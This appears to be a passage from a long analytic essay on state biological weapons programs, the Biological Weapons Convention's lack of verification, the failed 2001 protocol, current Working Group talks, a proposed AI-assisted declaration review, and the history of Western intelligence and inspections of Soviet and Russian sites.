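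Saddam nevertheless regarded Iran, with which Iraq had been at war since 1980, as the main enemy. In August 1983 Iraq began using poison gas to stop Iran's mass infantry assaults, and Saddam later credited chemical weapons with winning the war. Smithson argues that this success also revived the biological program. But Iraq restarted the program in 1983, when it had barely begun to use gas, so the success of gas better explains the program's growth later in the decade than its restart.

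Nassir al-Hindawi, a scientist and professor at Mustansiriyah University in Baghdad, also played a part by proposing in the early 1980s that Iraq develop anthrax and a toxin as weapons. The president's office sent his proposal to Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, and by the mid-1980s it had energized the program. According to Smithson, Iraqi scientists seeking research money and promotion in the ruling Ba'ath Party often pitched pet projects to officials who may not have understood the science. Ovchinnikov had made a similar pitch in Moscow, but the Soviet leaders he approached had a growing nuclear arsenal, while Iraq's leaders had just lost a reactor.

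Few people decided what the program would do. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, chose the agents and how to deliver them. He ran one of the security services and, from 1987, the country's military industries. The Ministry of Defense would have used the weapons but apparently did not supervise the work. About 500 people took part, far more than in most programs but less than a hundredth of the Soviet total. The head of the chemical weapons plant reportedly told Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who led the research from 1984, that he "did not want research to put on a shelf".

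Iraq wanted biological weapons to deter Israel and, if necessary, to use in war. In 1984 Saddam told his officers that threatening an enemy could work better than bombing him. Bombing might achieve 40 percent of the possible effect, he said, while holding the weapon up to the enemy's face would achieve 60. Iran knew about Iraq's gas because Iraq had used it on Iranian soldiers. But Iraq kept its biological weapons secret and later denied having them, so, like the Soviet ones, they could not deter anyone.

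Smithson adds that Saddam had a personal motive. He saw himself as a great Arab leader, a modern Nebuchadnezzar, and having unconventional weapons confirmed that view for him. Cross and Carus reject national prestige as a motive for any biological program, since governments hide these programs and fear the consequences of exposure. They are probably right about prestige abroad, but even a secret weapon can make a ruler feel more important.

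Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, after it had lost the Gulf War and a Security Council resolution had invited it to ratify. While it was building the weapons, it was therefore not bound by Article I and had only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A germ arsenal seems hard to reconcile even with that duty. Once Iraq ratified, any biological weapons it kept were a full violation. Its gas attacks were already illegal because it had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931.

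### South Africa and Rhodesia

In South Africa and Rhodesia the intended victims were mostly opponents of white minority rule. In the 1970s Robert Symington, a scientist, pressed Rhodesia's government to use poisons and germs against the African nationalist guerrillas it was fighting. Its political leaders were complicit, but Cross and Carus report that they tried hard to distance themselves from responsibility. South Africa's military began a secret program, Project Coast, in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. Officially it was meant to protect South African troops in Angola, where commanders feared that Soviet-backed forces would use chemical weapons.

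Both countries used biological agents against guerrilla groups, and almost nobody noticed at the time. Much of the appeal was that such attacks are hard to trace. An unexplained illness among guerrillas or the sudden death of a dissident may not look like an attack, and if it does, the government can still deny responsibility. Since 1945, intelligence and security services have run most biological weapons programs and have concentrated on assassination. According to Cross and Carus, the assassins who used biological weapons always chose toxins, not infectious germs.

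The usual military objections to biological weapons, that they act slowly and unpredictably, matter much less to a security service that wants to kill a few people without admitting it. Such a service also does not need a missile, a stockpile or a theory of how to win a war. But there is little evidence that this kind of killing helped Rhodesia or South Africa. Cross and Carus conclude that small-scale biological attacks have generally achieved little or nothing, and white minority rule ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994.

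South Africa signed the BWC in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, six years before Project Coast began. It was therefore the only one of the three countries fully bound by the treaty throughout its program. Any agent Project Coast made for killing people violated Article I.

Rhodesia could not join the BWC because no state recognized it after it declared independence from Britain in 1965. Britain was still the lawful sovereign and was bound by the treaty from March 1975, but it did not control the territory, so the Rhodesian program was outside the treaty in practice. But the Geneva Protocol and older rules of war against poison had long condemned such methods. Rhodesia became Zimbabwe in 1980, and Zimbabwe joined the BWC in 1990.

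### Why three nuclear powers gave the weapons up

Britain, France and the United States all ended their offensive programs by about 1970, before the BWC existed. Cross and Carus write that each government chose to rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The treaty cannot explain these decisions, and France did not join it until 1984.

Nixon's decision also relied on an estimate of Soviet thinking. According to Smithson, the CIA told him in 1969 that Soviet officers were skeptical of biological weapons because the effects were delayed and unpredictable and their own population was vulnerable. The agency believed that Moscow had some ability to retaliate with such weapons but would be very reluctant to use them first. Smithson calls this far off the mark. That seems too harsh for 1969, since Zilinskas found that a faction in the Soviet Ministry of Defense saw no need for the weapons then. The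 larger mistake was expecting the skeptics to prevail.

Having nuclear weapons made it easier for states to give up biological ones, but did not guarantee that they would. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program as its nuclear arsenal grew, and South Africa built six nuclear bombs during Project Coast.

### Rival explanations

Cross and Carus think that biological weapons have spread so little mainly because they are of little military use. They point out that almost nobody has used them, even in wars between states that had them. This alone is weak evidence, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and governments value those highly. But nuclear weapons are useful without being fired because everyone knows who has them. Only the United States and Egypt have ever admitted to having a biological capability while their programs were running, so most states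 with biological weapons neither used nor revealed them and gained little for their defense.

If the weapons are so useless, the two dozen programs need another explanation. Cross and Carus stress institutions and ambitious individuals. Scientists were decisive in promoting several of the programs, among them Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain and Shiro Ishii in Japan, as well as Symington and Basson. They knew that germs could in theory become weapons but rarely had more than a vague idea of how an army would use them. In some countries, officials looked for a military purpose only after the program had begun. The Soviet case fits this account well, and Iraq fits it in part. The Iraqi security apparatus took up a proposal from Hindawi, but Saddam's fear of Israel and Iran did not depend on either of them.

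Michelle Bentley, a political scientist, has argued that a moral taboo explains the lack of interest in biological weapons. Almost every program has been secret, which is evidence that governments expect others to condemn them, and Rhodesia's leaders plainly did not want their names attached to theirs. Cross and Carus accept that the norm matters but think the weapons' uselessness matters more, and that it also explains why so many states were willing to accept the ban. They note that the norm has been increasingly challenged but the number of programs has not grown. This evidence is limited because nobody can count secret programs reliably.

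Saddam Hussein's forces gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, so moral revulsion is unlikely to be why he held back Iraq's biological weapons in the Gulf War. Fear of American retaliation is a more plausible reason. In South Africa and Rhodesia, the taboo against biological weapons seems to have affected how officials hid the weapons more than whether they used them.

Cross and Carus cite studies of nuclear and biological proliferation that found no general pattern of states using biological weapons as a stopgap for nuclear weapons, although some writers call them a "poor man's atomic bomb". Iraq after Osirak is the best example of a state whose leaders did reason this way, but it kept trying to make a nuclear weapon in secret, which suggests that they did not regard biological weapons as an adequate replacement. South Africa had both nuclear and biological weapons, and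 Rhodesia, which was fighting guerrillas, had no use for a nuclear deterrent.

A related theory is that states build biological weapons because they fear that their enemies have them. This fear influenced the Allies in the 1940s and Iraq in the 1980s, and Soviet officials used it to motivate their staff. Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm its rivals, who arm in turn. But Cross and Carus find little evidence that a security dilemma has ever produced a biological arms race. For about a decade Russia has accused the United States and others of running secret programs, but no country appears to have started a program in response. An arms race would also be hard to run, since no state can see its rival's arsenal well enough to know whether it has caught up.

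Deniability best explains the South African, Rhodesian and assassination programs, but not the Soviet factories, which could produce far more than any covert operation would need.

The remaining theory is that more states will want biological weapons as biology advances. Genetic engineering did influence the Soviet decision, but mainly because it gave Ovchinnikov and Smirnov a new argument for money they already wanted. Elsewhere the prediction has failed so far. Biology has advanced enormously since the late 1970s, while the number of known programs has fallen from ten to between two and four. Cross and Carus add that a militarily useful program still needs money, organization and long experience, which new techniques do not supply. Their evidence covers states, however, and is a weaker guide to what would happen if the work became easy enough for a small group.

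Demand for these weapons was therefore real, but it seldom came from careful judgment about national defense. Saddam's government had the best case of the three, since it faced a nuclear-armed enemy and was at war with a second country. It had good reason to want a deterrent but little reason to choose a secret one, and the weapons did not save it from defeat in 1991. The South African and Rhodesian programs suited security services that wanted to kill without being blamed, and the Soviet program suited scientists who wanted laboratories and a general whose directorate was under threat.

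This affects the deterrence calculation, which compared a state's gains with its own losses. If exposure would do a country ten times as much harm as its program is worth, a 10 percent chance of exposure is just enough to deter a government that weighs all the gains and losses. But suppose the office running the program values it just as highly and would suffer only a twentieth of the loss, because the rest would fall on diplomats, exporters and later governments. The office then stands to gain unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a ban strong enough to deter a country can be too weak to deter the officials who propose the program.

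### Who is accused now

In its yearly report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs and are violating Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. It expresses concern about Iran and China but does not accuse either of having a current program.

The department believes that post-Soviet Russia absorbed the old program and never dismantled it. The public evidence is mostly about secrecy and buildings. Russia is renovating a Defense Ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on viruses as weapons. It has never mentioned its military sites in its confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that BWC parties have promised to make and that nobody checks. In its declarations on biological defense, it has repeatedly stated that there is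 "nothing new to declare". It has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. All this is consistent with either a weapons program or a secretive defensive one. The department may have better evidence in its classified reports.

The case against North Korea rests even more on classified evidence. North Korea joined the BWC in 1987, declared in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to report, and has submitted no declaration since. If the American assessment is correct, North Korea is also evidence against the poor man's bomb theory, because it has kept its biological program after acquiring nuclear weapons.

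The finding on Iran shows how much an accuser has to prove under a purpose test. The department believes that Iran still intends to work on biological weapons, and that it could turn lawful medical and defensive research into a weapons capability if its leaders asked. But the department does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. Iran has said in past declarations that it has no biodefense program and has carried out only "some defensive studies". It has submitted two declarations since 2011, and both were incomplete.

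China's alleged offensive program is mainly historical. The department dates it from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, which would overlap with China's membership of the BWC from 1984, and says it cannot tell whether China ever destroyed what it had. (The department also writes in one place that China signed the treaty in 1972, when China refused to.) It also objects to Chinese military research on marine toxins. China has submitted a declaration every year since 1989, and none has mentioned an offensive program.

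American officials held no talks with Russia or Iran about these charges in 2024. The department counts an effort as a state program only if the country's leadership has approved it, a condition that Article I does not contain. This definition would exclude the SS work that Hitler had forbidden, and it would make a program hard to prove if its leaders took care to leave no trace of their approval.

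Russia makes accusations of its own. In June 2026 Alexei Rtishchev, the general who commands its chemical and biological defense troops, said that documents published by the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, proved that Ukraine had violated the BWC. Feshchuk reported the claim for the Russian state broadcaster in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. Russia is at war with Ukraine, and laboratories may lawfully hold dangerous germs unless somebody intends to use them as weapons. Before the documents came out, Cross and Carus described Russia's earlier accusations of this kind as disinformation that few people outside Russia and its allies believed.

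European governments have since reported a new case of assassination, the use that Cross and Carus consider most likely. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, they said that epibatidine, a nerve toxin found in poison dart frogs, was used on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024 (Giordano, 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). Russia has always denied killing him. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes that the United States accepted the European finding as credible. She calls for inspections of suspect Russian sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both the chemical and the biological treaty cover toxins, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

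## Why does the treaty still have no inspectors?

One reason the BWC had no inspectors in 1972 was that the Soviet Union would not have let them in. That reason had weakened by December 1987, when the Soviets agreed to admit American inspectors to their missile sites under a nuclear treaty. Governments have since spent more than ten years discussing how to check for biological weapons, without agreeing to any inspections. The treaty's only permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit, an office of four people in Geneva that organizes meetings and collects paperwork.

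### Declarations that nobody checks

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biodefense programs, past offensive work, relevant laws and vaccine factories. Filing is a political commitment that isn't legally binding. The Soviet Union began filing in 1987, while Biopreparat was still operating.

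Many governments do not file at all. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) report in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that 136 of the 189 parties have sent in at least one declaration since 2020, but only 60 have done so every year. By mid-2025, 35 had never filed one. Filing is increasing, and CBW Events (2025) counted 117 declarations in 2025 by December, the sixth record year in a row. Smith and colleagues think most of the gaps come from a lack of staff and continuity, because one official often has to gather facts from several ministries. A missing declaration is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

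Most of the declarations that governments do submit are closed to the public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites a 2025 count in which 74 of 113 governments restricted theirs. Outside scientists or journalists could read the other 39, which came from about a fifth of the treaty's parties.

### Twenty-one measures

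In 1991 the parties also asked government experts to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. It examined 21 measures. Some, such as following a country's scientific publications or studying satellite images, needed no access to its territory. Others, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples or keeping monitors at a plant, took place on site. The experts asked how well each measure could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would endanger commercial secrets.

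VEREX found that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some measures, especially in combination, could increase confidence by making each country's activities more visible. Measures can support one another, because visitors need a declaration to compare with what they find in a building, and the prospect of a visit gives officials a reason to declare accurately. The gain can be large even if each measure is weak. Four independent measures that each had a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret program would together have a 34 percent chance, which is above the 30 percent that Alva Myrdal thought might be enough to deter cheating. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

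The VEREX experts had promised that checks would give greater visibility, but they had not promised proof. Governments that wanted inspections could therefore cite VEREX as evidence that checks were worthwhile, while opponents could point out that the checks would prove nothing.

### The draft protocol

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding agreement to strengthen the treaty. The group began work in January 1995, again under Tóth. In March 2001 he replaced a text full of unresolved alternatives with a draft protocol of about 200 pages, in which he proposed compromises on the points still in dispute.

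The draft would have required each government to declare its biodefense program, its highest-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites. Staff of a new international organization would have visited a random selection of the declared sites to check the declarations' accuracy. The visits would have been short, and the host country would have controlled what the visitors saw. If a declaration was unclear, other parties could have asked for an explanation and, if that failed, proposed a further visit.

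A party that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation of a particular facility, an outbreak or an alleged attack. The organization's executive council would have decided on the request. This would have been the largest change to the existing rules, because no state would have had a veto like the one the permanent members have in the Security Council.

### Why the United States said no

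President Bill Clinton called for an international inspection system for the BWC in 1998, but his officials disagreed about what it should contain. George W. Bush's administration reviewed the draft after taking office. On 25 July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted the weapons, and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

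The compliance argument was that the protocol would create false confidence. A government with a secret program would not declare it, and visitors to its declared sites would find ordinary laboratories. It could then cite the clean visit as proof of innocence. Honest countries would bear most of the burden, since they would declare the most. Mahley thought this could not be fixed, because making inspections intrusive enough to find violations would also make them more harmful to lawful American work.

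Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had claimed the visits would catch every cheat. A false declaration would itself have been a violation, often one easier to prove than an intention to make weapons. Intelligence agencies could also have compared declarations with their own information, and would have had a place to take their suspicions. The American argument depended on the idea that governments would put too much trust in a visit that found nothing wrong, but the United States had its own intelligence and was free to keep doubting. American negotiators had also pressed for narrower declarations and lighter visits during the talks, which contributed to some of the weakness that Mahley criticized. The warning about false confidence was reasonable, but it was a better argument for strengthening the draft than for having no checks.

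The national security argument concerned biodefense. The United States had the world's largest declared defensive program, and officials feared that declarations and visits would show an enemy which diseases American troops were and were not protected against. The draft let the host country withhold sensitive details, but an inventory of defensive projects can be revealing even without them.

The case for secrecy looked different six weeks later. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* reported three secret projects that the United States had left out of its yearly declarations. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same, and had used it only for harmless organisms. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain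 of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine.

Officials said all three projects were defensive, and nobody has shown otherwise. But Article I bans weapons designed to use germs for hostile purposes, and government lawyers had disagreed about whether the bomblet was lawful. If another country had secretly done the same work, American analysts would probably have seen it as evidence of a weapons program. The projects support both sides of the argument over inspections, because the administration wanted to protect such work from inspectors, while other governments become suspicious when they learn of it from a newspaper.

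The argument about company secrets came largely from the drug industry. A production strain or manufacturing process can be very valuable, and a trained visitor might learn a good deal by looking at the equipment. Companies also feared that a visit would look like an accusation. PhRMA, the main American association of drug makers, opposed random visits and wanted inspectors to enter a plant only to investigate a specific charge.

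Supporters of the protocol pointed out that drug companies already let government regulators into their factories, and that chemical companies had accepted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The comparison with regulators is imperfect, since they must obey their own country's secrecy laws, while an international team might include citizens of a country with competing firms. A stronger argument was that Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug industries, and their governments were willing to finish the protocol. Inspections did put company secrets at risk, but governments could have reduced that risk by controlling access. The risk seems to have mattered more in Washington because officials there already thought the protocol would do little for security.

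### Other governments' objections

Mahley's speech spared several other governments having to decide. Russia had pressed for agreed lists of agents and quantities. These lists would have made inspectors' work simpler, but a government could have weakened the purpose test by arguing that anything unlisted was lawful. China had resisted broad declarations and intrusive visits. China, Iran, Pakistan and others had also objected to Tóth replacing the older text with his own compromises.

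The deepest disagreement was about trade. Article X of the BWC gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Iran and many developing countries argued that the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western suppliers, violated that right. They wanted the protocol to restrict such controls. The suppliers replied that Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so they had to be able to refuse a sale. The United States and its European allies both held this view.

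The protocol's success would therefore have been doubtful even if the United States had accepted it. Dozens of delegations had spoken in favor of finishing it, but a government can easily praise a text that it expects another government to reject. After the U.S. rejection, the governments with doubts did not have to say what terms they would have accepted.

### How one state can stop the others

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so it could adopt a text only if no party objected. If each of 189 states had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that none objected would be 0.99 to the power of 189, or about 15 percent. Governments do not decide independently, and most small states will not block an agreement alone, but negotiators still have to satisfy the least willing government.

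A majority vote would not have solved the problem, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The other parties could have opened the protocol for signature without the United States, as some of their supporters urged. But they would then have been inspecting one another while the country with the largest biotechnology industry and biodefense program stayed outside, and Russia and China would have had a good excuse to stay out too. The need for consensus made the American refusal decisive in July 2001, but the deeper problem was that inspections need the consent of the governments that others most want to inspect.

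The review conference later that year nearly collapsed. On its last day, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and delegates saved the conference only by suspending it for a year. When they returned, they agreed to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance, but not verification. The Ad Hoc Group has not negotiated since 2001, but nobody has abolished it. The parties stated in 2022 that their new Working Group did not replace the old mandate, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats this. Governments that still want a binding protocol can therefore point to an existing mandate, but they have been unable to use it.

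### The Working Group

The parties took up verification again at their ninth review conference, in December 2022. They created the Working Group, open to all parties, to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, and gave it 60 days of meetings from 2023 to 2026. Compliance and verification was one of its seven subjects, and all its decisions required consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said it had broken a 21-year deadlock.

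The group first tried to agree on two smaller steps. One was a science mechanism, a standing system of experts to tell the parties what new biology means for the treaty. The other was a cooperation mechanism to help countries obtain training and equipment under Article X. Negotiators have tied the two together because some governments care mainly about one and some about the other. In December 2024 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, proposed a special conference to set up both. One state party objected, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, and the proposal failed. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, described Meyer's response in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) as the most furious speech he had seen in international diplomacy.

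The Working Group then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. By the end of that December's session, delegates had agreed on about half of Meyer's draft report, so they added a session in February 2026. Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by the end of the August session, they had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the text. But delegates accept each paragraph only provisionally, and in August several objected in the formal meeting to wording they had accepted in private talks. Meyer had also said in February that what remained might be the hardest part.

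The draft proposes another working group on verification rather than inspections. The group would consider mandatory declarations, visits and off-site checks, ways of investigating an alleged violation, and whether the treaty needs its own organization. Under the October 2025 version, it would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. The treaty is therefore unlikely to have inspectors before the 2030s, even if the present talks succeed.

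The parties agree that the new group should exist, but they disagree about what it may discuss. Its mandate could mention "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase the parties chose in 2022 to leave open whether the measures would be binding. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some governments say that no effective verification system can be voluntary, while others think a legally binding core could have voluntary additions. The United States questioned the phrase again in August. It also wanted verification to cover only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other governments want it to cover every article. Including Article X would let them use the system to challenge refusals to sell them equipment.

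Russia and Iran have been the most persistent objectors in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in international bodies, and their statement mentioned the BWC. In February the Russian delegation called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, and Meyer firmly rejected that description after three years of talks. In public, Russia presents itself as constructive. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said the parties could reach consensus on some issues, and stressed cooperation under Article X.

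The United States has also been isolated on some points. In August it was the only delegation that spoke against letting donors other than states parties, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. It alone held out against a text on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. Guthrie concludes that a few delegations are holding up an agreement that most could accept. That is probably right about the package as a whole, but the dispute over export controls is much wider. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists it among the issues still deeply contested after the August session, and it was also one of the main disputes in 2001.

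The Working Group's tenth session, the last under its mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates by video message that the treaty still had no body to assess new science, no dedicated means of cooperation and no way to verify compliance. The parties' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the tenth review conference, in 2027. Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Individual delegates have begun to talk quietly about moving the work to a different forum. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which could cover investigations of alleged use but would not help anyone find a secret factory.

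### The offer of an AI system

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a worldwide push for compliance with the BWC, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a critical analysis of the speech published by The Trench, reported finding no official text of the prepared remarks and suggested that other parts of the government might not have agreed to some of the policy comments. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised the parties to spend less time analyzing the details and to use the political opening. The speech was a change from 2001, since an American president was now asking for verification, but American negotiators were still questioning legally binding measures eleven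 months later.

The most practical use of such a system would be to read the yearly declarations. They arrive in several languages and formats, some as scanned paper forms, and few governments have the staff to compare them. Software could put them into a common format, compare each with the same country's earlier declarations and flag missing or inconsistent entries. A government could also use it to check its own declaration before filing. Smith and colleagues found that nobody had yet used AI tools for BWC reporting, though customs and financial authorities use similar tools.

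A more ambitious system would compare the declarations with other public records, including budgets, purchasing notices, patents, scientific papers and trade data. Software would flag unusual patterns, such as a sharp change in a country's purchases or a sudden fall in publications from a busy laboratory, both examples from Georgetown Security Studies Review. An analyst would examine each case, and a government could then ask the other country for an explanation under Article V. This would resemble several of the off-site measures VEREX examined, but it would be faster and cover far more material.

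VEREX found the same weakness. Peaceful and hostile work can leave the same records, and when they do, better software cannot tell the two apart. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories worldwide do relevant work and five of them are making weapons. A very good system might flag four of the five and only 1 percent of the others, but that would still be about 104 suspects, 100 of them innocent. These figures are invented, but any search for something so rare will have the same problem. To find the four, someone has to question the staff, examine the records and perhaps take samples, and a government has to let them in.

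Without such access, other governments can mistake a lawful activity for a violation. The accused government could offer an explanation, but the BWC has no body to weigh it. Smith and colleagues note that the parties also have no agreed procedure for assessing or contesting an AI system's results, and warn that such a system might amplify their disagreements. It would also examine open countries more closely than secretive ones, because their published declarations and research would give it more material to analyze.

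Another problem is who would run the system. Given its accusations against the United States, Russia is unlikely to accept the findings of American software. An international office could run the system instead, but the parties would have to agree by consensus to create and pay for it, and they have spent years arguing over whether to add a few staff to an office of four. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting with a voluntary one-year trial that uses only public information and existing declarations. The organizers would judge the trial by whether declarations became more complete and whether governments answered the resulting questions.

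## Could intelligence or inspections have caught the violators?

One American objection to the 2001 protocol was that inspectors would not catch a cheating government. By then, experts had inspected suspected biological weapons sites in two countries, though not under the BWC. British and American teams visited Soviet and Russian laboratories between 1991 and 1994, and UNSCOM, the United Nations commission for disarming Iraq, worked there from 1991 to 1998. Before these inspections, Western governments had only intelligence, and even they had not found it convincing.

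### What the West saw before 1989

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs. A U.S. government report from the following year, cited in Koblentz's *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003), described useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling as "nonexistent". The agencies then lost many of the people who might have filled the gap. Christopher Davis, a former British defense intelligence specialist, recalls in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let experienced staff retire or move to other work.

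The Soviet military tested germs in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. According to Smithson, German intelligence files had pointed to the island, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed a guarded military site with towers. But in 1965 American analysts declined to classify it as a biological test site, partly because its test grids were small and unlike those at American proving grounds. The comparison was reasonable, but the analysts' main model for a biological test site was American. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency was still calling the island a "candidate".

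Factories were harder to recognize. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, photographs could show the bunkers, but nothing else about the exterior revealed the huge weapons plant inside. An analyst would have had to pick out such buildings from other factories and institutes across the Soviet Union, which covered more than eight million square miles.

By the 1980s, American agencies had concluded, roughly correctly, that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. They had linked at least seven military facilities to it, identified the council that supervised it and inferred from Soviet scientific papers that researchers were trying to genetically engineer germs. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said these estimates lacked credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times". Koblentz later argued, in an essay on his book *Living Weapons* for the website Rorotoko,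 that intelligence on the Soviet program was better than people commonly think. Both judgments can be right, because the agencies had identified a real program but could not prove it existed or measure its size.

The evidence was also easy to dismiss because, Smithson reports, the British and Americans assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not want biological ones. Davis calls this "nuclear blindness", the mistaken belief that only the size of the bang matters. He recalls that in 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. The assumption had some basis, since it held for Britain, France and the United States. But officials who thought a secret program was very unlikely needed strong evidence to change their minds, and photographs of ordinary-looking buildings were weak evidence.

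Doubts continued even after Soviet scientists began to defect. One American military scientist who questioned Ken Alibek in the 1990s dismissed his description of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy".

Intelligence agencies have also reported programs that did not exist, most damagingly in Iraq in 2003. Koblentz notes that the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen about thirty years later, while Cross and Carus's count of actual programs has fallen since the late 1970s. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Western governments suspected too few countries in the 1970s and too many later.

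### The visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories

Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 gave Britain and the United States specific claims to check. They pressed Gorbachev privately, and in 1990 he invited their experts to see Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed and describes them in a chapter of the *Verification Yearbook 2002*. His account is especially valuable because the teams' reports remain classified, though he was hardly neutral.

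In January 1991 a joint team went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, an excuse Kelly calls spurious. At Vector, technical staff said they were doing research on smallpox, a disease already eradicated, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said some sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. None of this proved that anyone was making weapons. But the explanations did not match what the visitors knew from Pasechnik about the institutes' work.

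Accounts differ on whether Gorbachev meant to deceive the visitors. According to Smithson, the Politburo planned to show them only sites that staff had carefully cleaned up, and Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume afterwards. Koblentz writes that in May 1990 Gorbachev had secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop its research, development and testing, but that its head, Yuri Kalinin, got a loophole into the decree and then kept it from his institute directors. If Koblentz is right, officials were misleading Gorbachev as well as the visitors.

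Moscow wanted visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had taken part in the weapons program that Nixon closed. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, the team found old storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, and it claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly saw this as an obvious attempt to match the Western charges. Whatever the motive, the accusation was a false alarm because it treated a lawful situation as a violation, though the equipment it cited was real.

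In September 1992 the three governments formalized the process in a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of company secrets. Western teams visited plants at Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993. The following January they visited Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found signs of weapons work done since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about these sites but did not produce a "smoking gun".

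The Trilateral Agreement then failed, mainly because Russia never let the visitors into its military sites. They did inspect Biopreparat, but Kelly thinks it was on the edge of the program, and their access even there was limited. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations of concern, but Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site, so the visitors could go next door only if they gave up one of the four sites they were entitled to see. Rules discussed in 1994 limited each visit to two days.

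The Russian return visits also caused trouble for Western governments. In February 1994 a Russian team inspected two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of them a ruined weapons factory from the Second World War. Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm the company's commercial interests, but anger over them spread through the American drug industry and contributed to the rejection of the protocol seven years later.

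A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians suspected the company because it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With advisers from two government ministries, its staff answered the Russians' requests comfortably and showed that the plant had never done banned work. The contrast with Pfizer rests on only a few cases, but it suggests that a company's preparation affects how much an inspection harms it.

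Kelly regrets that the Western side accepted reciprocity, because it drew attention away from Russia and let Moscow make accusations of its own. He concedes that it also kept the process going. Treaty negotiators would have no choice, however, because governments are unlikely to accept one-sided inspections. The Pfizer dispute is therefore a fair indication of what BWC inspections would involve.

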